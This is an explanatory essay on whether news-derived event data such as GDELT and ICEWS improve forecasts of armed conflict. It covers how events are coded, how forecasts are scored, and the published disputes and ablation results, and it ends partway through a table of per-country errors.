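# Do news-derived event data such as GDELT improve forecasts of armed conflict, and do they help explain it?

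## How news becomes event data, and how a conflict forecast is scored

Event data are records of political actions (who did what to whom, when and where) that software extracts from news reports. Researchers add them to statistical models that forecast armed conflict. Researchers disagree about whether adding event data makes forecasts more accurate than using only hand-coded records of violence and country statistics, and about whether it helps explain why a conflict developed as it did.

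Most of the argument concerns two datasets. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, is free, very large and goes back to 1979. Its newer version updates every 15 minutes and, according to GDELT (2016), draws on news in 100 languages, 65 of them through machine translation. ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, began as a US government project and became public in early 2015. It leaves out events inside the United States because US rules restrict funding for research that might affect domestic affairs. Both datasets classify actions with a coding scheme called CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations). Its developers designed it to study third-party mediation, according to Parus Analytics' *CAMEO Event Data Codebook*, and it was used for forecasting only later.

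### From a sentence to a monthly count

Take an invented news sentence: "Police in Kano, Nigeria, arrested 40 opposition supporters at a rally on Tuesday."

The software finds the actors by matching phrases against a dictionary. Lautenschlager's *ICEWS Events and Aggregations* describes the ICEWS dictionary in detail. It lists named people and groups with their affiliations, along with generic "agents" such as police or students. The software attaches a country to an agent only when it codes a sentence, so it would code the arresting party in Kano as "Police (Nigeria)". GDELT instead combines three-letter codes, giving NGACOP for the police and NGAOPP for the opposition. The dictionary's label replaces the reporter's, so a group that an article calls "radicalized terrorists" is recorded as insurgents if the dictionary lists it that way.

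Next, the action gets a code. "Arrested" corresponds to CAMEO code 173, "Arrest, detain, or charge with legal action". *CAMEO Conflict and Mediation Event Observations Codebook* (Schrodt and Yilmaz, 2007) lists 20 broad types of action, from 01 (make a public statement) to 20 (unconventional mass violence), most of which have two levels of subtypes. For example, type 17 is coercion, 172 is administrative sanctions, and 1723 is a curfew. A minister's remark is coded as a statement only if it isn't also a threat, a demand, an apology or something else with its own code.

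For the place, GDELT's software picks out every location in the article, takes the one closest to the description of the action and stores the coordinates of its centre. "Tuesday" becomes a calendar date. GDELT's *Data Format Codebook* (2013) lists 58 fields for each row of the daily files. For the Kano arrest, with a made-up number of mentions, the important ones would look like this:

| Field | Value |
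|---|---|
| Day | 20260303 |
| Actor1Code | NGACOP |
| Actor2Code | NGAOPP |
| EventCode | 173 |
| EventRootCode | 17 |
| QuadClass | 4 (material conflict) |
| GoldsteinScale | -5.0 |
| NumMentions | 12 |
| Location of the action | Kano, Nigeria |

None of the 58 fields holds the number 40. NumMentions counts how often articles refer to the event, so it measures press attention, though GDELT suggests using it as a rough guide to importance.

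Forecasting models usually work with country-months, so researchers have to turn the rows into monthly numbers, which they can do in many ways. Attinà, Carammia and Iacus (2022), in *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net*, kept only events from the lead paragraph of an article and built five monthly series for each of the 20 CAMEO types, 100 in all. Suppose the Kano arrest is Nigeria's only coercion event in March. That month's value is then 12 in the series of mentions and 1 in the plain count. Weighting the count by the Goldstein score gives -5, weighting it by the class number gives 4, and weighting it by both gives -20. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that the class numbers don't run from least to most conflictual, since material cooperation has a higher number than verbal cooperation. Attinà and colleagues agreed but argued that this mattered little for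 forecasting, because their method drops any series that doesn't help to predict.

ICEWS offers far more choices. Its software filters events by the country and sector of each side (government against dissidents, for example) and by type of action. It then counts the remaining events, counts the days with at least one event, or computes the sum, average or spread of the intensity scores. Lautenschlager counts 10,752 resulting variables for every country and month, of which the ICEWS forecasting models used about 500. Small decisions in the dictionary affect these variables. For example, the dictionary listed the Congolese rebel leader Laurent Nkunda as a permanent member of the CNDP militia, but it classed the CNDP as a violent group only from December 2006 to January 2009. The count of government-dissident events would therefore omit an encounter between Nkunda and the government in 2004.

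Raw event counts also rise and fall with the amount of news published. *gdelt events* (2026), an unofficial copy of GDELT posted on Hugging Face by the user hsilvosa, has 430,941 rows for 1979, 66.3 million for 2015 and 40.7 million for 2025. The roughly 150-fold increase between 1979 and 2015 is too large to reflect only a rise in real events. Some researchers therefore divide the number of conflict events by the number of all events. In *The shape of things to come*, Chiba and Gleditsch instead kept the raw counts and let the counts' estimated effect change over time.

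### The Goldstein scale and the four classes

The score of -5.0 in the Kano row comes from the Goldstein scale, which runs from -10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative). Joshua Goldstein published the original in 1992 for an older coding scheme called WEIS, and the political scientist Philip Schrodt later made a version for CAMEO. In *Draft 0.5B1 of a CAMEO scale* (2007), Schrodt wrote that he made it "in an ad hoc manner", as the original had been made. He matched the codes that had an equivalent in WEIS, filled in the rest and stretched the extremes. He added that small changes in the values made no difference to results in his tests, and that he disliked scaled event data.

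Some scores changed a lot from the original, though. A military retreat scores +0.6 in the *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data* and +10.0 in *CAMEO Scale* (Schrodt, 2007). The score for calling a truce rose from +2.9 to +9.0.

The score depends only on the type of action. A riot of ten people gets the same score as a riot of ten thousand, and one killing gets the same score as a thousand. Lautenschlager notes that bigger events partly make up for this because they attract more stories and so tend to produce more rows. A peaceful rally (-6.5) counts as more hostile than the arrest of the people attending it (-5.0). Adding up scores over a month can also hide what happened, because a firefight (-10) followed by a surrender (+10) sums to zero, the same as a month with no events. Chiba and Gleditsch tried summed scores and found little evidence that they improved on simple counts.

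A coarser alternative is to sort the 20 CAMEO types into four classes, by whether an action consists of words or deeds and whether it is cooperative or hostile. The grouping below is Chiba and Gleditsch's, and the scores are from Schrodt's list.

| Class | CAMEO types | Examples and their Goldstein scores |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal cooperation | 01–05 | Make a statement (0.0), negotiate (+7.0) |
| Material cooperation | 06–09 | Give humanitarian aid (+7.4), declare a ceasefire (+9.0) |
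| Verbal conflict | 10–14 | Criticise (-2.0), threaten military force (-7.0) |
| Material conflict | 15–20 | Arrest (-5.0), fight with small arms (-10.0) |

Researchers don't all assign event types to the same categories. Chiba and Gleditsch count protest (type 14) as verbal conflict, while *clean-data.R*, a script from a software package for ICEWS data, counts it as material conflict and moves investigations (type 09) from material cooperation to verbal conflict. Two studies of "material conflict" may therefore differ in whether they include protests, which is worth checking before comparing them.

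Most event data record talk. Of the 889.6 million rows in the *gdelt events* copy, 61.7% record verbal cooperation. Consultations alone, such as visits, phone calls and negotiations, make up a quarter of all rows. Material conflict accounts for 14.2%.

### Hand-coded conflict data and structural variables

Event data have to improve on what forecasters already had, and they already had quite a lot.

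The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden compiles the Georeferenced Event Dataset (UCDP GED). Its researchers go through a set of news sources every month and more specialised sources in a second pass. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh 2026) defines an event as an incident in which an organised actor used armed force against another organised actor or against civilians and caused at least one direct death, at a specific place and date. The dataset covers 1989 to 2025 and distinguishes violence that involves a government on one side (state-based conflict), violence between non-state groups, and one-sided violence against civilians. Every event has a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths. Once fighting between a pair of opponents has killed 25 people in a calendar year, the dataset includes all their deadly incidents, even those from years with fewer deaths.

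ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) covers a wider range of events. It records protests, riots and "strategic developments" such as peace agreements as well as violence, and sorts them into six event types and 25 sub-types. It includes battles in which no one died, and where reports of deaths conflict, it records the most conservative figure. Trained researchers around the world code reports in more than 75 languages and release the results weekly.

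UCDP GED would not record the Kano arrest, because nobody died. ACLED would probably record it as a "Protest with intervention" with zero fatalities. That sub-type includes peaceful protests at which the police arrest people.

Structural variables are slow-changing characteristics of a country, such as its income, population, regime type, and whether some ethnic groups are shut out of power. In a guide to event data for the journal *All Azimuth*, Schrodt and Yonamine observed that most empirical studies of conflict over three decades relied almost exclusively on these variables, measured once per country per year. Forecasters now use them in large numbers. Before adding GDELT, Attinà and colleagues had 653 variables for each country, including 363 World Bank development indicators, 129 measures of political regimes from the V-Dem project, 48 variables from UCDP GED and 8 from ACLED. Some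 of the 653 change faster, including monthly conflict deaths and records of elections and coups.

### Forecast targets

"Forecasting conflict" can mean several quite different tasks.

Predicting that an ongoing war will continue next month is fairly easy, because wars seldom stop that quickly. Predicting onset, the start of a conflict in a place that was at peace, is much harder. Onsets are rare. An earlier study that Chiba and Gleditsch built on had 26 in its test decade, 2000 to 2009. Spread over roughly 170 countries and 120 months, that is about one country-month in 800, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would be right more than 99.8% of the time without predicting a single onset. A model that predicts conflict in general, without separating onset from continuation, can score very well because it correctly predicts that ongoing wars will continue. Chiba and Gleditsch separate the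 two by fitting one equation for moves from peace to war and another for moves from war to peace.

Other forecasts concern the number of deaths. Here too, last month's figure is a strong guide to next month's, so a model can do well by repeating it. To remove that advantage, the teams in Uppsala and Oslo that run VIEWS (the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, a public forecasting system) asked entrants in their 2020 competition to forecast the change in deaths. The target was the change in the natural logarithm of one plus the number of deaths from state-based conflict. The logarithm keeps a few very bloody wars from outweighing everything else. A rise from 9 deaths to 99 is a change of ln(100) - ln(10), or about 2.3, and so is a rise from 0 to 9. A model that repeats the last known figure now forecasts zero change everywhere, which is correct for most quiet countries but wrong in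 the places people worry about, where the number of deaths is changing.

A forecast's horizon, or how far ahead it looks, also matters. In that competition, the data ended in August 2020 and the forecasts covered October 2020 to March 2021, two to seven months ahead.

### Scoring a forecast

Any serious comparison uses an out-of-sample test, in which researchers fit the model to data from one period and score it on data from another. In the study with 26 onsets, for example, researchers fitted the model to data from 1960 to 1999 and tested it on the following decade. Such a test is clearly needed when variables outnumber observations, because an ordinary linear regression can then reproduce the past perfectly and still be useless for forecasting the next month. Attinà and colleagues, for instance, had more than 700 variables and 368 months of data per country.

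To measure how much event data improve a forecast, researchers compare a model that includes them with a baseline, the same model without them. One way to do this is ablation, which means removing one group of variables, refitting the model and measuring how much the error changes. The change depends on which variables remain. If the model already includes UCDP GED data showing that fighting has intensified, GDELT's count of the same fighting will add little, however accurate it is.

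For deaths, or changes in deaths, the usual score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower is better. Suppose that nothing changes in nine of ten countries, and in the tenth the log of deaths rises by 2. A baseline that always forecasts zero change is off by 2 once, so its MSE is 4/10 = 0.40. Suppose a model with event data forecasts half of the rise, a change of 1, but noise in the news makes it forecast changes of 0.6 in the nine quiet countries. Its squared errors are 1 for the tenth country and 0.36 for each of the others, 4.24 in total, so its MSE is 0.42. The model scores worse than the baseline, although only the model forecast any of the rise. If the noise had been 0.5 instead of 0.6, the model's MSE would have been 0.33, better than the baseline's.

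For yes-or-no outcomes such as onset, models give probabilities, and the most common score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen conflict case above a randomly chosen peaceful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.30 and 0.08 to two countries that went to war, and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 to three that stayed at peace. There are six ways to pair a country that went to war with one that stayed at peace. The model ranks the country that went to war higher in five of these pairs, and gets only the pair with 0.08 and 0.10 wrong, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

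AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so dividing all five by ten leaves it unchanged. The Brier score also depends on their size. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with conflict counted as 1 and peace as 0, and lower is better. The forecast for the five countries scores 0.27. A forecaster who knew only that two of the five would go to war, and gave every country a probability of 0.4, would have a better Brier score of 0.24, but an AUC of 0.5. Event data can therefore improve a model on one measure and make it worse on the other, so it matters which one a study reports.

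### Where and when

A model that uses only income, population and regime type can get a respectable AUC across the world, because it ranks Somalia as higher risk than Switzerland every month, and that is nearly always correct. But its inputs barely change from month to month, so its forecast for Somalia barely changes either. It therefore has almost no basis for predicting which month in Somalia will be bad, and its AUC within one country will be close to 0.5.

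Researchers expected event data to help because news reports might show when a conflict is about to start. Chiba and Gleditsch began with a model of political grievances, such as the exclusion of ethnic groups from power, and observed that most of its measures change little over time. The model could identify countries with a motive for civil war, but hardly ever when a war would start. News reports can cover what happens before the first death puts a conflict into UCDP GED, such as dissidents organising, the government arresting them, or talks beginning or breaking down. Chiba and Gleditsch expected that material conflict would tend to come before the start of a war, and that hostile acts by dissidents against the government would be the more informative kind, since a civil war requires somebody to organise to fight the state. They expected material cooperation, above all concessions by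 the government, to come before the end of a war.

ACLED also records some of these early signs, especially protests, so machine-coded event data are not the only possible source of information about timing. But machine-coded data are available sooner, go back further than ACLED in many countries, and include the threats, demands and negotiations that hand coders mostly leave out.

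## The case that event data improve forecasts

### The timing argument

The main argument for event data is that they could help predict when a war will start. Structural variables barely change from month to month, but counts of protests, threats and arrests do, and proponents hope that these counts change in a recognisable way before a war.

It is easy to check that the counts change. Predictive Heuristics' *The right kind of variance* (2014), a post on the blog of the political scientist Michael Ward's forecasting group, does this by splitting the variance of each variable into two parts:

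Σ(x_ct − x̄)² = Σ(x̄_c − x̄)² + Σ(x_ct − x̄_c)²

Here x_ct is the value for country c in month t, x̄_c is that country's average, and x̄ is the average over all countries and months. The first term on the right measures differences between countries, and the second measures changes within countries over time. If income is 38 in Denmark and 2 in Mauritania in both of two months, all the variance is between countries. If one country has 1 protest in the first month and 9 in the second, and another has 3 and then 7, both average 5, so all the variance is within countries.

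In monthly data for 2001 to 2013, income, regime type and the number of excluded ethnic groups varied mostly between countries. Average income had a mean of $10,684 and a standard deviation of $15,400 across countries, but within a country it usually changed by between -4% and +8% a year. ICEWS counts of protests and of government violence against dissidents varied about as much over time as between countries. Counts of protests in neighbouring countries varied almost entirely over time.

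Event counts are useful for forecasting only if they change before a war starts, so anyone arguing for them needs a reason to expect that. Variation over time is not enough, because random numbers also vary over time, as Predictive Heuristics points out, and they predict nothing.

Civil wars usually grow out of smaller confrontations. Frank (2026), in a dissertation on how armed conflicts emerge, treats civil war as a process with stages, in which protests and rebel mobilisation precede the transition to war. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, argue that the outcome depends on how the government deals with its citizens' demands, and that violence is likely to escalate if institutions prevent it from either accommodating or repressing unrest. They mention Burkina Faso, where the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin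 found that the mechanisms in their theory of civil war had operated but no war had followed. A model of background conditions can't distinguish a country like this from one where the same conditions led to war. Event data might, because they record what the government and its opponents did next.

If records of these actions supply the missing information about timing, a model that uses them should forecast a rising risk for a country as war approaches.

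### Newspaper coverage before wars

Some of the best evidence that news coverage changes before wars comes from counts of newspaper articles rather than event data. *Early Warning Signals for War in the News* (2014), by the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux, uses about a century of digitised newspapers. Chadefaux counted the articles each week that mentioned a country together with words associated with conflict, and turned the counts into a weekly index of risk for that country.

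The number of such articles rose sharply before wars. Using only information available at the time, Chadefaux could predict the onset of war within the next few months with up to 85% confidence, and the forecasts had better AUCs and Brier scores than existing methods. The warning signs appeared more than a year before wars between countries and about six months before civil wars. The study covered more than 200 wars, far more than any of the event-data studies below had available to test their models.

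But Chadefaux counted news reports, and event data are records of actions. An article about growing fears of war would raise Chadefaux's index even if it described no action that CAMEO could classify. The study therefore supports the claim that news contains early warnings, without showing that the warnings survive when software reduces the news to who did what to whom. (Newer models that work directly from the text of articles try to avoid that reduction.)

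### Event sequences before conflict in Asia

In *Predicting Intra-State Conflict Onset*, D'Orazio, Yonamine and Schrodt (2011) used ICEWS data for an early test of whether the weeks before a conflict look different from other weeks. Of the 29 Asian countries in the data, they analysed the 15 that had at least one month of conflict between 1998 and 2010. They left out countries like Australia and New Zealand because correctly predicting peace there would have made the model look better than it was.

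For each of the four classes, they counted weekly events between the government and rebels, and between rebels and everyone else. They arranged these eight weekly counts into 12-week sequences. They defined an onset as the start of a rebellion, an insurgency, a domestic crisis or domestic violence after at least three months of peace. This definition was much broader than civil war and gave 53 onsets.

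Their first result gave little evidence of a standard path to war. They measured how far apart pairs of sequences were and used a model to infer from the distances what had followed. It correctly identified 83% to 87% of the pairs in which both sequences came before continued peace, but only 14% to 19% of those in which both came before a conflict. The sequences before continued peace resembled each other, mostly because they contained few reported events involving rebels, while those before conflicts differed from the peaceful ones and also from one another.

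D'Orazio and colleagues therefore stopped looking for a typical escalation, and instead averaged 120 randomly chosen sequences that came before continued peace. They then measured how far other sequences were from this average. One measure allowed a sequence to shift a week earlier or later, since the same build-up might start slightly later in one country than in another. A statistical model converted the distances into a probability of onset. They fitted this model to a random half of the cases, tested it on the other half, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

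The abstract gives an accuracy of more than 75% one and two months ahead, while the conclusion gives over 80%. The average AUC was above 0.7, with a sensitivity above 0.6 and a specificity above 0.8. If sensitivity has its usual meaning, the model detected more than 60% of the onsets and correctly classified more than 80% of the peaceful sequences.

An accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than always predicting peace, which would have been right about 70% of the time in this sample of 53 sequences that led to conflict and about 120 that didn't. Peaceful sequences were far more common in the full data for these countries, which had 3,984 of them and the same 53 onsets. If the model had a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8 there too, it would correctly predict 32 onsets and raise about 800 false alarms, so roughly one warning in 26 would be correct. With the same sensitivity and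 specificity, more than half of the warnings in the sample would be correct.

The AUC is the better measure to take from this study because it doesn't depend on the mix of cases. A value above 0.7 among countries that were all prone to conflict suggests that event counts contain information about onset. It is weaker evidence about forecasting in practice, because the random halves mixed earlier and later years. A forecaster in 2005 couldn't fit a model to data from 2009, and wouldn't know which 15 countries would have a conflict by 2010. D'Orazio and colleagues also didn't compare event data with structural variables or hand-coded records of violence, so the study can't show how much event data add to them.

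### Forecasting months of conflict

Ward and colleagues combined event data with country characteristics for most of the world. They first tested the kind of model they wanted to replace, Fearon and Laitin's well-known model of civil war, which uses variables such as income, population, mountainous terrain and regime type. They estimated each country's risk for 1999 and used those estimates to forecast onsets from 2000 to 2009.

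The forecasts were poor. The test had 1,310 country-years, 40 of them with an onset. At a warning threshold of 0.1, the model predicted 15 onsets and raised 245 false alarms. At 0.5, it raised no false alarms but predicted only 2 onsets. Its AUC was 0.65. Since the inputs stayed at their 1999 values, each country's forecast changed only through a formula that accumulated its risk for every year without a war.

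Ward and colleagues used monthly data from 1997 to 2011 for their own model. The model included ICEWS records of high-intensity events between government and opposition (such as protests, fighting and killings) and low-intensity events (such as demands and threats). It also included child mortality, democracy, autocracy, the share of the population excluded from power, and low-intensity conflict in neighbouring countries. Each country had its own intercept, a starting level of risk estimated from that country's history.

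The coefficient was 1.74 for high-intensity events and 1.00 for low-intensity events, both clearly different from zero. The model's AUC was 0.98 on data not used to fit it. At a threshold of 0.5, it correctly identified 199 of 286 months of conflict and raised only 33 false alarms in 1,781 peaceful months.

It would be easy to conclude that adding event data raised the AUC from 0.65 to 0.98, but the two models were predicting different things. Fearon and Laitin's model had to predict the start of a war, up to ten years ahead. The new model had to predict whether a country would be in conflict in a given month, including months in the middle of a war that had already been going on for years. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), the group's own summary of the work, calls the 286 cases "conflict onsets", which makes the result sound much better than it was. Only four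 of them were onsets. The model gave these probabilities around the time each conflict began:

| Country | Start of conflict | Month before | Month of start | Month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | December 2011 | 0.25 | 0.26 | outside the test period |
| Nigeria | March 2011 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Syria | October 2011 | 0.00038 | 0.00037 | 0.00039 |
| Libya | March 2011 | 0.00043 | 0.00044 | 0.00044 |

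The model did rate Senegal and Nigeria as risky. But the timing argument implies that risk should rise as war approaches, and the forecast did not rise noticeably in any of the four countries between the month before the conflict and the month it started. Syria's forecast is the hardest to reconcile with this argument. By October 2011 the country had been through seven months of mass protest and violent repression, the kind of escalation that event data are supposed to detect, and the model still put the chance of conflict at less than one in 2,000. The country intercepts may be partly responsible, because a country with no conflict in the years used to fit the model starts from a very low risk, which even a large increase in events may not outweigh.

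The figure of 199 out of 286 is little evidence of what event data contribute to forecasts. A forecaster who predicted that every country at war last month would be at war this month, and every other country at peace, would have missed only the four onsets. This rule would have raised some false alarms when wars ended, and it would do worse several months ahead. Ward and colleagues explain in a footnote that they avoided comparing their model with one based on past conflict because they didn't consider such a model a theoretical explanation of onset. That is a reasonable position on explanation, but past conflict is the obvious baseline for judging how much event data add to accuracy. They also didn't report results for their own model with the event data removed.

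The same gap between predicting persistent and new violence appears with much more detailed data. Christopher Blattman and colleagues forecast violence a year ahead in Colombia and Indonesia, using two decades of local violence data and hundreds of annual risk factors. Their models reliably identified places with persistently high violence, but predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly.

### Blair and Sambanis's escalation model

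A fairer test of the timing argument would therefore forecast onset and compare event data with structural variables. Blair and Sambanis (2020) set out to do both in *Forecasting Civil Wars*. They thought earlier researchers had lost much of the value of ICEWS by combining its more than 300 kinds of action into a few broad totals. One such total, "material conflict", includes many actions that mean different things in a theory of escalation. Blair and Sambanis instead selected specific kinds of event, guided by research on protest, repression and rebellion, and called the result the escalation model.

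They compared it with four models that used event data with less guidance from theory. The "quad" model used the four classes, "goldstein" used Goldstein scores, "cameo" used CAMEO event types, and "average" combined forecasts. They also compared it with models based on countries' structural characteristics.

The escalation model had an AUC of 0.82 for onsets over a one-month window and 0.85 over six months, and up to 0.92 in some other versions. Blair and Sambanis reported that it beat both the other event models and the structural ones. They concluded that theory improves forecasts, and that over short periods "process can substitute for structure". They also registered in advance a list of the 30 countries at highest risk, so that the forecasts could be checked against later events.

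Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, repeated the analysis and disagreed with almost all of this. Ward is the researcher cited above, so the criticism didn't come from an opponent of event data. Most importantly, they found that the escalation model came out ahead only because Blair and Sambanis had calculated its AUC from a smoothed curve. With the usual unsmoothed curve, several of the supposedly theory-free event models did better.

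They also found that Blair and Sambanis had implemented two of the structural alternatives incorrectly. And when scoring their forecasts for the first half of 2016, Blair and Sambanis had used countries where a civil war was under way rather than countries where one had started. Like the scoring in the 2013 study, this gives a model credit for predicting that existing wars will continue.

Blair and Sambanis (2021), in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, called the claim that their escalation model did worse "false". They considered the other criticisms misguided or inconsequential, and argued that the dispute was only about whether to smooth the curves, which they described as a subjective choice. They reported that in further tests the model did as well as or better than the alternatives on a range of measures.

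### Smoothed and empirical ROC curves

A ROC curve shows the trade-off between detecting war onsets and raising false alarms. To draw one, a researcher starts with a warning threshold so high that the model never warns, then gradually lowers it. At each threshold, the researcher plots the share of onsets the model detects against the share of peaceful cases in which it raises a false alarm. The AUC is the area under this curve.

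The empirical curve uses these points as they are. Blair and Sambanis's test data contained only 11 onsets, so the curve rises in steps of 1/11, one for each onset the threshold passes. The area under the curve equals the share of pairs, each with one conflict case and one peaceful case, that are ranked correctly.

The smoothed curve in this dispute depends on an extra assumption, that after a suitable rescaling, the model's scores for onsets follow one bell curve and its scores for peaceful cases follow another. The whole ROC curve then has the form

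share of onsets caught = Φ(a + b·Φ⁻¹(t)),

where t is the share of false alarms and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number a reflects how far apart the two bell curves are, and b reflects their relative widths. The area is Φ(a/√(1 + b²)). With a = 1.3 and b = 1, for example, the AUC is 0.82. With the same a and b = 0.5, it is 0.88.

There is a reasonable case for smoothing, because the steps in the empirical curve are partly due to having few cases. With thousands of onsets, the curve would be almost smooth. But 11 onsets are too few to show whether the bell-curve assumption is right or to estimate the width of the onset curve precisely, and the AUC can depend a lot on that width. The empirical curve adds no assumption about shape, though it is still very sensitive to individual cases. If a model moves one of the 11 onsets from the top of its risk ranking to the middle, its empirical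 AUC falls by 0.5/11, or about 0.045, which is more than the difference between the escalation model's one-month and six-month scores.

I would rather not have to choose between the curves, and it turns out not to be necessary. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, used the smoothed curves, which favour the escalation model, and asked whether its lead was larger than chance could produce. They repeatedly resampled the test data to estimate 95% confidence intervals for each AUC:

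| Model | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 0.66–0.95 | 0.64–0.93 |
| Quad | 0.63–0.95 | 0.60–0.90 |
| Goldstein | 0.62–0.93 | 0.68–0.93 |
| Cameo | 0.65–0.95 | 0.58–0.92 |
| Average | 0.65–0.95 | 0.60–0.92 |

The intervals overlap almost completely. In direct tests of the escalation model against each of the other four, the p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.47, so none of the differences was close to statistically significant. (Kapoor and Narayanan's main text attaches the one-month interval to an AUC of 0.85, which Blair and Sambanis gave for six months. With intervals this wide, it hardly matters.)

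### Theory against brute force, and events against structure

The exchange was mostly about whether a few events chosen with the help of theory forecast better than all the events in ICEWS combined. The evidence doesn't support the claim that they do, because their lead depends on the smoothing and could easily be chance even then. The evidence that theory-free models are better is also weak, since it comes from the same 11 onsets. Both teams ended up recommending that researchers test theories through prediction, which is sensible, but this test was too small to settle much.

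The argument about smoothing doesn't show whether event data beat structural variables, because all five models in the table use event data. If the "cameo" model is really better than the escalation model, that counts against Blair and Sambanis's theory, but it could support using ICEWS data.

The evidence still supports the modest claim that event data alone can rank onsets well above chance. The lowest end of any interval in the table is 0.58, and guessing would score 0.5. The evidence is much weaker for the larger claim that event data do this better than structural variables. Beger and colleagues found errors in two of the structural models that Blair and Sambanis used for comparison, and Kapoor and Narayanan's significance tests didn't include the structural models. With so few onsets, a modest advantage over a correctly built structural model would also be hard to detect.

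These AUCs are also difficult to use as evidence about timing because they pool countries and months. About half of the variance in event counts is between countries, so the counts, like structural variables, could score well just by identifying dangerous countries. To show that event data help predict when wars start, researchers would need to rank the months within each country or show that forecasts rise before wars. Of the forecasts above, only those of Ward and colleagues can be followed month by month around individual onsets, and they were nearly flat.

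Blair and Sambanis described process as a substitute for structure. Forecasters already have structural variables, which are free, so a substitute makes forecasts more accurate only if it predicts better or adds something when combined with them. Blair and Sambanis reported that combining the two helped over short windows, and Chiba and Gleditsch found a modest and inconsistent gain when they added event data to a model of political grievances. Neither comparison shows what event data would add for a forecaster who also had an up-to-date, hand-coded record of recent violence.

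## The case that event data add little or make forecasts worse

Unlike the studies above, Attinà and colleagues tested what GDELT adds to a large set of hand-coded conflict data and structural variables. Adding it made their forecasts of conflict deaths in Africa slightly worse. They had chosen GDELT and thought it might improve accuracy, so they had no reason to seek this result.

### The 2020 VIEWS competition

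Their model was an entry in the 2020 VIEWS competition. *Lessons from an Escalation Prediction Competition*, by the organisers Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2022), reports that forecasting systems had become good at predicting that violence would continue but still missed sudden rises and falls, so the organisers made the change in deaths the target. Teams could forecast it for whole African countries or for squares of about 55 by 55 km. By the deadline of 30 September 2020, 15 teams had submitted 17 entries, nine of which covered countries.

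Each team made two sets of forecasts. One set covered October 2020 to March 2021, which was still in the future, so nobody could have fitted a model to it. But large changes in violence are rare, and a single war can dominate the scores over six months. The organisers therefore also asked for forecasts of the 36 months from January 2017 to December 2019, using only data from before each forecast. For example, a team forecasting January 2017 two months ahead could use data up to November 2016. Two months was the shortest horizon because the UCDP figures come out about a month late.

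The organisers told the teams that MSE would be the main score. They also used TADDA, which adds a penalty for predicting the wrong direction of change, and checked how much worse the average of all the entries became when they left one out. For comparison, they supplied a random forest (a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees) with more than 400 variables, and a model that always forecast no change.

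Attinà and colleagues report that their entry ranked fourth by MSE out of twelve sets of forecasts for 2017 to 2019, and seventh out of twelve for the true future. The twelve include the two comparison models and the average of all the entries. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't show what GDELT contributed, because the entries differed in their methods as well as their data.

### A separate elastic net for each country

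Forecasters usually fit one model to all countries. Attinà and colleagues fitted a separate model to each country, because they thought the causes of conflict differ too much between countries for one model to work everywhere. They also fitted a separate model for each forecast horizon.

The models could select from 753 variables, of which 653 came from VIEWS and 100 were GDELT series (five versions for each of the 20 CAMEO types). For the first forecasts in the 2017–2019 test, they had only about 320 months of data on which to base that selection.

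To cope with having more variables than months, they used the elastic net, a form of regression with a penalty for large coefficients. For a forecast k months ahead, it chooses the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β that minimise

(1/(N − k)) Σ (yᵢ₊ₖ − β₀ − βᵀxᵢ)² + (λ/2) [(1 − α) ‖β‖₂² + 2α ‖β‖₁]

Here xᵢ contains the values of the variables in month i, yᵢ₊ₖ is the outcome k months later, and N is the number of months. The first part is the average squared error on past data. The second part is the penalty, in which ‖β‖₂² is the sum of the squared coefficients and ‖β‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values.

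The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0 there is no penalty, and the method is ordinary regression. The number α sets the mix of the two kinds of penalty. With α = 1, only the absolute values count, and the method is the LASSO, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero and so drops those variables. With α = 0, only the squares count, and the method is ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but drops none. Attinà and colleagues used α = 0.5. (They write that λ = 1 gives the LASSO, but the formula shows that it is α = 1.)

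Suppose a model has one variable, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and ordinary regression gives it a coefficient of 0.32. With λ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, the elastic net reduces this to (0.32 − 0.1)/1.1 = 0.2. It would reduce an ordinary coefficient of 0.08 to zero.

When several variables are closely correlated, the LASSO tends to keep one and drop the rest, while the elastic net tends to keep them all and divide the effect among them. Attinà and colleagues preferred the elastic net's approach because it makes the model easier to interpret. It also lets several versions of the same GDELT count enter the model together more easily.

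The method produced forecasts for 35 of 52 African countries. Most of the other 17 had too few deaths or too much missing data. For nine of the 35, the algorithm failed to converge, so Attinà and colleagues used the historical average instead.

### The forecasts without GDELT

They then removed the 100 GDELT series, refitted the models and compared the errors for 2017 to 2019. The average MSE was lower without GDELT at every horizon. The difference was 0.006 two months ahead, 0.035 four months ahead, and between 0.021 and 0.023 at the other four horizons. Two versions of TADDA gave the same result. (It is easy to read these figures the wrong way round, because the study labels them a performance loss from removing GDELT. They are the error with GDELT minus the error without it, so a positive number means that GDELT made the forecasts worse.)

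The effect varied a lot between countries. These are the errors seven months ahead:

| Country | MSE without GDELT | MSE with GDELT | Change from adding GDELT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 4.613 | 4.856 | +0.243 |
| Mozambique | 5.637 | 5.878 | +0.242 |
| Mali | 1.935 | 2.163 | +0.228 |
| Chad | 4.276 | 4.398 | +0.123 |
| Cameroon | 1.155 | 1.233 | +0.077 |
| Kenya | 1.638 | 1.705 | +0.067 |
| Seven other countries | | | +0.119 in total |
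| 18 other countries | | | 0 |
| Uganda | 0.343 | 0.341 | -0.002 |
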